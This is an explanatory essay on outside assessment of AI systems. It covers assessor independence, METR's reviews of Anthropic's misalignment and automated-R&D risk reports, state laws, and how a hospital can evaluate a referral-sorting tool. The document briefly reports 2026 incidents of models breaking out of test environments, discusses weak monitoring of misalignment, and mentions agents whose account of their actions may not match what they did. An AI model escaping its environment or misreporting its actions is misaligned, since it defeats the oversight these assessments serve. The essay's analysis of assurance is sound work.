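Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have designed an assessment that covers both how an organisation built a system and what resulted. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, class ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance that organisations mainly use to govern themselves, and offer their framework for outsiders. It has four parts:

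- a responsibility matrix, which sets out who should be involved at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring;
- an interview protocol, with questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects;
- a maturity matrix, which grades each aspect of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading";
- a report template, with recommendations and an overall grade.

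The assessor interviews people in each role and collects the data, code, models and documents, then uses the maturity matrix to grade process and outcome separately. For example, one process grade depends on whether the team studied how staff do the task now, and the matching outcome grade depends on whether the system fits the organisation's work better than the current method. The lowest overall grade is for systems the assessor could not judge because of inadequate access.

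The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed for the tool partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

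The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed, a user of the system, wanted to know how the model affected the people it was meant to help but had no way to get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the system and had lost knowledge along the way.

An accuracy test would have missed nearly all of this. The document tool could have tagged every page correctly and still been useless. That is a good argument for interviews, but there is very little evidence that this framework improves AI systems.

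Kim and colleagues did not collect data on either model's performance, so the trials cannot show whether an assessor using the framework would notice a false accuracy figure. The document tool had already failed, which makes the causes of failure easier to find. The researchers also used that case to design the maturity matrix, so the matrix has been tried on only one system that did not shape it, the housing tool. Nobody has yet measured whether organisations act on the recommendations, or whether doing so improves their systems.

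The other evidence comes from interviews with six experts, whom the team found through its own contacts and referrals. The experts saw a ten-minute presentation and mostly thought the framework was sound and usable. One found it too general, and another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a large car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance, sponsors the university centre that funded the research, along with NIST. Kim and colleagues call their results exploratory and want long-term studies that compare teams with and without the framework.

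### What makes an assessment trustworthy

An assessor from outside the company may still depend on it. Kalkar and three colleagues give the most detailed recent account of how to prevent this, in a paper on independent verification organisations, which would need a licence to assess AI systems. All four work for evaluation organisations and could benefit from a larger market for assessments, but many of their proposals would also restrict assessors.

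Many assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Vendors who choose their own assessor can also shop around for one that will pass their product. If each of five assessors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unfit product, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will pass it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Kalkar and colleagues compare shopping for an assessor to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another.

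Under one proposal, companies would pay into a compulsory fund and an independent administrator would assign the assessors. Assessors would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, and could not sell advice to the companies they assess. One model for the proposal is the US board that oversees company auditors, which is funded by compulsory fees on listed companies, though those companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The UK's financial regulator is a closer precedent, since it can appoint a reviewer itself and make the firm pay. A group of hospitals could get some of the same independence now by hiring an assessor together.

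The scope of an assessment matters as much as its funding. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. Kalkar and colleagues want the assessor to write a plan before testing begins that states the question, the system version, the intended use, the people affected and the methods. They also want the report to separate the planned tests from anything the assessor explored later. *Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), goes further and sees a need for inquiries whose scope and conclusions no one but the assessor can constrain.

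Assessors also need information from both the developer and the buyer, and either can delay an assessment. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system and failed to give the state's auditors complete and timely data when they asked. Kalkar and colleagues think "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

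The company should be able to respond to the findings but not suppress them. Under the proposal, the company and the oversight body would see the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the assessor examined, the result and its limits. A buyer would learn how the system performed in its own setting without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

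Finally, somebody has to check the assessors. Kalkar and colleagues suggest approving each organisation only for particular kinds of work, reviewing a random sample of its assessments, and withdrawing approval if the work is poor. Individual assessors could take proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do, with some tests disguised as ordinary cases. An accreditor could give an assessor a tool with a known error rate and check whether the assessor's figure matches it.

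Most of these institutions do not exist yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's problems. Few people are qualified to do the work, and some of them work for the leading AI companies. These people often know each other socially and think alike about risk, and rules on payment cannot fix that.

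### Findings that do not transfer

Even a good assessment covers only what the assessor examined. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not transfer automatically to another workplace, group of users, jurisdiction or consequential use. It should also not be treated as a verdict on a developer or brand in general, and a new version needs a new review.

"Automatically" is the important word, because a buyer can sometimes justify a transfer. Suppose an independent assessor confirms that the letter-reading tool gets 98% of typed letters right and 78% of handwritten ones. A clinic where 80% of letters are handwritten should not expect 96%, but it can work out its own estimate:

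0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 78% = 82%

This assumes that the clinic's handwriting is no worse than the handwriting in the test, which the clinic could check with a small local sample. If the assessor had published only the overall figure, the clinic could not have done the calculation. The clinic also could not use the finding to judge how well the same tool lists allergies.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

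An outsider can agree with a developer's conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate. This happened in October 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims (misalignment) was low.

METR's best guess was that this was right. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

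How long a conclusion lasts depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to do much harm, it may rise with the next model even if the safeguards stay the same. Likewise, an assessor might agree that a hospital can safely use the letter-reading tool, but only because a pharmacist checks every list. The hospital would then need a new assessment before it stopped the checks.

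METR was also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Imagine a method that gives the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be only 54% sure that the risk is low after getting that answer:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

These numbers are invented, but they show why a reassuring result from an insensitive test is worth so little.

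Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they checked an argument and did not test the models. Still, the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions. The right to veto is a problem even when a company does not use it, because readers never learn about the reviews that a company blocks. METR disclosed the terms, which at least let readers take them into account.

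METR also criticised Anthropic's reasoning in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition. Anthropic argued in that edition that catastrophic risk from AI that automates research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported this.

In November, METR reviewed the same topic in the August edition, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. That is a reasonable compromise, though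 outsiders still cannot check a finding without seeing the evidence for it.

### The dispute over mandatory assessment

METR could do this work because Anthropic gave it access. Whether developers should have that choice became a political question in 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access much like an employee's. On September 29, the White House released an accord with leading AI companies that called for outside auditors or evaluators.

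Desai objects that the accord does not say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The objection is sound, although her company would probably gain from stricter rules. Critics can also point to the accord's first results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

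One of the four, Apollo Research, had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing the model and using it internally. Apollo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the 2026 incidents in which models broke out of their test environments support it, since tests of a finished model come too late to prevent such incidents.

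Others doubt that more access or new legal duties will be enough. As its title suggests, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of such access useful. CDT expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest, but in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) it warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's hiring law as a mandate that seems too narrow to change what employers do. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), CDT adds that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

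The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments "where appropriate" but says that they cannot replace a developer's internal work. Its members are the companies that a mandate would bind, and its report dates from August 2025, before the current dispute. But the Forum reasonably points out that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

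The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a related objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), though she does not oppose outside assessors. She writes that companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute about the risk of losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. An audit under those conditions would rest largely on the auditor's judgement.

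This objection is much weaker for ordinary products. A pharmacist can write down the correct drug list for a letter, and an assessor can count how often the tool matches it. The case for a legal duty is therefore strongest where a product can do serious harm and assessors already know how to measure its errors. Kalkar and colleagues take a similar view of which uses need an outside assessor. The same model might need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

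### What the laws require

American legislators have mostly gone the other way and started with catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues list the main measures as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large developers of frontier models need a yearly independent audit on catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | The state will approve verification organisations, but nobody has to use one |
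| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A voluntary pilot in which up to five approved organisations assess AI systems |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission will study the idea |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary licence for verification organisations |
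| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Very large developers would need an assessment every six months |

Of the enacted state laws in the table, only Illinois's requires audits. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law does not name a body to decide who meets that standard. The audits will cover the developers of the largest models, not the companies that build products on them, so a hospital in Chicago will not learn from them how often its letter-reading tool gets a dose wrong.

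Connecticut's pilot is closer to what buyers need because it covers AI systems and not just models. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, which is a fair reward if the assessment was thorough. But if the assessment was narrow, the company could use its certificate against a patient who sues over a wrong drug list, even though the assessor never tested the tool on a handwritten letter.

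## How can a buyer tell whether a system suits the intended use?

Even if an outsider has verified a vendor's test results, those results describe only the cases tested. To find out whether the system suits the intended use, a buyer can compare the test conditions with its own, recalculate the results for its own base rate and choose a threshold. The buyer can then try the system in stages, starting where a mistake cannot hurt anyone.

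Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 referral letters a month, and 2% of them concern patients who need an appointment within days. Clerks sort the letters and pick out about 60% of the urgent ones, which a nurse reads the same day. The other letters wait about three weeks for a doctor. A vendor offers a tool to do the sorting. In the vendor's test, which an independent assessor has repeated, the tool had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 95% of its alerts were correct.

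### Comparing the test with the use

| | Vendor's test | Hospital's use | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults referred to two specialties | All ages and specialties | Test the missing groups |
| Base rate | Half the letters were urgent | 2% are urgent | Recalculate the PPV |
| Input quality | Typed letters | One in five is a scanned fax | Test faxes, or leave them to the clerks |
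| Language | English | Some letters are in French | Test those letters separately |
| Task | Find patients who need an appointment within two weeks | Find those who need one within days | Relabel some letters and test again |
| Cost of each error | All errors counted equally | A miss delays care by weeks, while a false alarm takes a nurse ten minutes | Set its own threshold |
| What staff do | A nurse read every letter, flagged ones first | The nurse reads only flagged letters that day | Run a live pilot |

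A buyer can correct for the base rate with arithmetic, but most of the other differences need new tests. The difference in the last row may be the most serious, because it could make a sensitivity that was safe elsewhere dangerous at this hospital. Where a nurse reads every letter, one that the tool misses reaches her an hour or two late. Here it would wait three weeks.

### The same tool at a 2% base rate

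| | Vendor's test | Hospital, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Urgent letters | 500 | 200 |
| Urgent letters flagged | 450 | 180 |
| Urgent letters missed | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms | 25 | 490 |
| Alerts that were correct | 450 of 475 (95%) | 180 of 670 (27%) |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns. The PPV falls because the hospital has 49 ordinary letters for every urgent one, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary letters.

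The 27% PPV is only a forecast, and it depends mostly on specificity. If specificity at the hospital were two points lower, the nurse would get 196 more false alarms a month and the PPV would fall to 21%. If sensitivity were two points lower, the tool would miss four more urgent letters. Because the vendor tested only 500 ordinary letters, chance alone could put the true number of false alarms anywhere from about 330 to 710 a month. The vendor may also have filled its half-and-half sample with clear examples of both kinds, in which case the real PPV would be lower.

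A tool with a PPV of 27% may still be worth using. The nurse would read fewer than four letters for each urgent one she found, which may be a good use of her time.

### Setting the threshold

The hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more urgent letter. Suppose its doctors and nurses settle on 30. If the tool gives well-calibrated probabilities, it should flag a letter when

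probability of being urgent > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 30), or about 3%. The hospital can compare settings by their net benefit, which is the number of urgent letters found minus one-thirtieth of the false alarms. The table assumes that the tool's scores follow bell curves of equal width for urgent and ordinary letters.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Urgent letters found | False alarms | Net benefit | Urgent letters found if the nurse can read only 480 alerts |
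|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 190 | 980 | 157 | 78 |
| 90% and 95% | 180 | 490 | 164 | 129 |
| 81% and 98% | 162 | 196 | 155 | 162 |
| 73% and 99% | 145 | 98 | 142 | 145 |

On costs alone, the vendor's setting of 90% and 95% is the best of the four. But if the nurse has 80 hours a month for alerts and each takes ten minutes, she can read only 480. If she reads them in order of arrival, she will leave 190 of the 670 alerts unread, and some of those will be urgent. She would find more urgent letters with a stricter setting that raises fewer alerts. With one that raised exactly 480, she would find about 171, a sensitivity of 86%. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers) gives a general method for calculating net benefit when resources are limited.

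Whether a tool is worth using at all also depends on the base rate. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, propose judging a model by the range of base rates and cut-offs at which it does more good than harm. With the vendor's setting and the 30-to-1 trade-off, the tool is better than flagging nothing if more than about 0.2% of letters are urgent. Above about 24%, the hospital would do better having a nurse read every letter the same day, if it had the staff.

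### A plan with pass marks

The hospital can now write down what it will test, what counts as a pass and when it will stop. The numbers below are based on the setting that raises 480 alerts.

| Stage | Cases | Pass mark | Stop early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past letters | 200 urgent and 1,000 others | The tool flags at least 163 of the urgent letters | The tool cannot read more than 1% of the letters |
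| Silent trial | One month of live letters, about 200 of them urgent | The same sensitivity, and no more than 480 alerts | The tool flags 35 or fewer of the first 50 urgent letters |
| Live pilot | 300 urgent letters, half sorted by the tool and half by clerks | The nurse reads more of the urgent letters the same day in the tool's half, by more than chance would explain | A patient comes to serious harm after a miss, or alerts exceed the nurse's time for two weeks |

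The hospital set the pass mark at 163 because it wants a clear improvement on the clerks' 60%. It requires the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to be at least 75%, which takes 163 correct alerts on 200 urgent letters. A tool with a true sensitivity of 86% has about a 97% chance of reaching that mark. A stricter requirement or a smaller test would often reject a good tool. The same tool would fail nearly half the time if the lower end had to be at least 80%, and more than half the time if the hospital kept the 75% but tested only 50 urgent letters.

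### Past cases

Past letters are the easiest place to start, because the hospital can search its records for patients who turned out to need urgent care. Labelling 1,200 letters at five minutes each would take 100 hours. The hospital should choose the threshold using a separate set of letters, and reweight the results to match the 2% base rate.

Some evaluators test on at least 100 cases with the condition and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept this rule of thumb as a starting point but recommend calculating the number for each model and setting, because the rule can give a sample that is too small or too large. To show how small samples can mislead, they simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, with 100 patients in each. Across these tests, the measured risk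 among patients with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool reads each letter as it arrives while the clerks carry on sorting, and nobody who handles the letters sees its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), which argues for local evaluation in health care, notes that hospitals can also use this stage to choose thresholds and test how a system fits into the workflow. A silent trial may also be easier to get approved. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a tool that managers in Britain's National Health Service could approve as a service evaluation because its output did not influence care. Staff then used the results to configure the tool and prepare its safety case.

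Silent trials can expose faults that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in ultrasound images of infants. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in a silent trial with 523 kidneys, because it classified every kidney as blocked.

The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and more often had a blocked right kidney, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format, since the model was trained on JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model with the new data and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version.

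Clinicians had set a target of 90% sensitivity in advance, since a missed blockage would do the most harm. In the second trial the model reached 97% to 99%, but with a specificity of only 52% to 54%. The threshold was more cautious than the clinicians intended, so adjusting it might have avoided some false alarms. The sensitivity is also uncertain, because the 75 observations of blocked kidneys came from only 28 patients.

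The method works outside medicine too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed the 100 people it rated most likely to become homeless, while officials continued to allocate rental assistance as usual. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, about the share the researchers expected. With so few people, the 95% interval is wide, from 15% to 31%. The result supports the predictions but cannot show whether rental assistance would have helped those people, so the team planned a randomised trial next.

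To measure sensitivity, the hospital needs to know which of the letters the tool did not flag were urgent. Reading a random 500 of them would not help much, because only about 29 of the 9,520 unflagged letters would be urgent, and the sample would probably contain one or two. But a doctor already reads all of those letters within three weeks, and could record which ones should have been flagged. This would take little extra work, though the hospital would have to wait up to three weeks for the results.

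*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was true of the patients on site, and they reported relatively little about how people would use the system. The review also found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

### The live pilot

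Only a live pilot can show what staff do with the output. The hospital could assign each letter at random to the tool or the clerks and compare what share of urgent letters the nurse reads the same day. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% takes about 150 urgent letters in each group, which would take six weeks to collect. To limit the harm from misses, a doctor could read the unflagged letters within one week instead of three during the pilot.

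Faster reading does not guarantee that patients fare better, as two studies of nearly the same product show. AI Consult is a language-model assistant that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave it to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics in early 2025. For *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), 108 physicians rated 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped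 analyze the results.

A later randomised trial at 16 clinics focused on patients' outcomes, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

| | With AI Consult | Without |
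|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Odds ratio after adjusting for clinic and clinician | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | |

The raw rates slightly favour the clinicians without the tool, while the adjusted odds ratio favours those with it. The two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic, which may explain the reversal. The trial did not show that AI Consult prevented treatment failures, but the tool did improve notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as judged by an expert panel. A buyer could reasonably count that as a success if the goal is better records, but not if it is healthier patients.

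The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, which the researchers calculated would take about 9,000 visits. A smaller benefit may exist that it could not reliably detect. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients. A safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Smaller pilots could sensibly use the same kind of review.

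The first study also found problems that appeared only in live use. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers came too late to be useful, and Penda had to rebuild part of the software. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as those without it. Penda could make that comparison because the tool was also running silently for the second group. Penda then introduced coaching and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers, and they began to act on more of the alerts. The 16% and 13% partly reflect the coaching and rankings, so a buyer who installs the software without them should expect a smaller effect.

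Some tools have done well in trials with people. A Swedish trial of 105,934 women compared radiologists using AI to help read mammograms with the standard practice of having two radiologists read each one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was not worse by more than a set margin. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

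### The decision

A system can pass overall and still fail on part of the work. Suppose the referral tool flags 141 of 160 urgent typed letters (88%) and 26 of 40 urgent faxes (65%). Its total of 167 is above the pass mark, but 65% on faxes is barely better than the clerks' 60%. The hospital could approve the tool for typed letters and have the clerks keep handling faxes.

If the tool narrowly fails, the hospital will be tempted to run another month. A tool with a true sensitivity of 78% has about a 13% chance of reaching 163 in one month, but about a 35% chance of doing so in at least one of three months. Allowing at most one extension and judging the two months together is safer.

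The approval should also state when the hospital will withdraw the tool, for example if its sensitivity falls below 75% in any quarter. If the hospital does withdraw it, it will need clerks who can still sort letters. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on clinical AI in use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### Language-model assistants and agents

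The stages are the same for a language-model assistant, but experts have to score the answers. Suppose the hospital wants an assistant to draft replies to referring doctors. It could have the assistant draft replies to 300 real requests and two clinicians score each draft separately, which takes 50 hours in total if each clinician spends five minutes on a draft. If none of the 300 drafts contains a dangerous error, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1%.

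Small samples can be falsely reassuring. Penda's staff audited 100 random cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 11 unsafe and 31 somewhat unsafe. The version and the mix of cases differed, so the rates are not directly comparable. But even if 1.1% of the early advice had been unsafe, an audit of 100 cases would have found none of it about a third of the time.

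To make the scoring consistent, Korom and colleagues gave physicians a five-point scale, on which 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error, and agreed examples of each score. They also had a second physician rate about a quarter of the visits. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the visits, the fall in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. A buyer who relied on the automated scores would have overestimated the benefit.

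An agent also takes actions, so evaluators have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. Singapore AISI recommends measuring whether an agent's actions match its account of them. If the agent must follow a fixed procedure, evaluators can compare its steps with that procedure. For open-ended tasks, where several routes may be acceptable, checking the final state is better, such as whether the right appointment is in the calendar.

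Silent trials are harder to run with agents. If the agent cannot book an appointment, someone has to simulate the booking system's response before the agent can take the next step. In a conversation, the patient's second message responds to what the staff member wrote, not to the assistant's silent draft. A silent trial therefore mainly tests the first step, and the hospital needs a test copy of its systems to test the rest. In the live pilot, a person can approve each action at first, and the hospital can later stop requiring approval for actions that are easy to undo.

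*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent trials for high-risk uses but treats validation as a continuous process because these systems change often. The AI Consult trial illustrates how quickly results become outdated. It tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026.

### Does every buyer need to repeat the tests?

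If 500 hospitals each spent 100 hours labelling letters for the same tool, they would use 50,000 hours, nearly 30 years of one person's work, and most would reach much the same answer. This duplication is a fair reason not to repeat large tests, and no single hospital should try to repeat the mammography trial, for example. But buyers can rely on such trials only where they exist. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

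The objection is weaker for small tests for local faults. Another hospital's results would not have revealed the file-format problem in the kidney trial, and the hospitals in the sepsis study needed very different cut-off scores. Results may carry over better between similar sites. The effect of AI Consult varied little between Penda's 16 clinics, which share managers and record software, though the data could not rule out larger differences.

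Similar buyers could therefore share the expensive tests and each run a cheap check. If five comparable hospitals have already measured the referral tool's sensitivity at around 86%, a sixth could run it silently for a week, during which about 50 urgent letters would arrive, and investigate if the tool flags 35 or fewer of them. This check would catch a fall in sensitivity to 60% about 95% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 0.3% of the time if the tool works as expected. It would often miss a fall to 78%, so the hospital would still need to monitor the tool in use.

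Statistical work supports smaller tests when the aim is to make a decision, because more cases are unlikely to change the decision if the evidence already points clearly one way. Riley (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, considers how much more data would help someone decide whether to use a model. In a case study of a model for COVID-19 patients, this approach required considerably fewer cases than the usual one, which aims to measure calibration precisely.

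Sharing test results works only if buyers can tell which results apply to them. Singapore AISI notes that results for whole systems are hard to compare across settings and calls for shared reporting standards. Under NIST's draft framework, each organisation builds an assessment around its own goals, which suits local decisions but may make it harder to pool results. At a minimum, a hospital that shares a result should give the version, the threshold, the base rate and separate figures for each kind of letter. It should also share results for tools it rejected, since vendors are unlikely to tell other buyers about them.

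Buyers could share test environments too. Penda offers outsiders a working test copy of AI Consult for $700 plus up to $500 a month, subject to an agreement. A group of clinics could split that cost and try the tool on their own invented or anonymised cases before any of them installed it.
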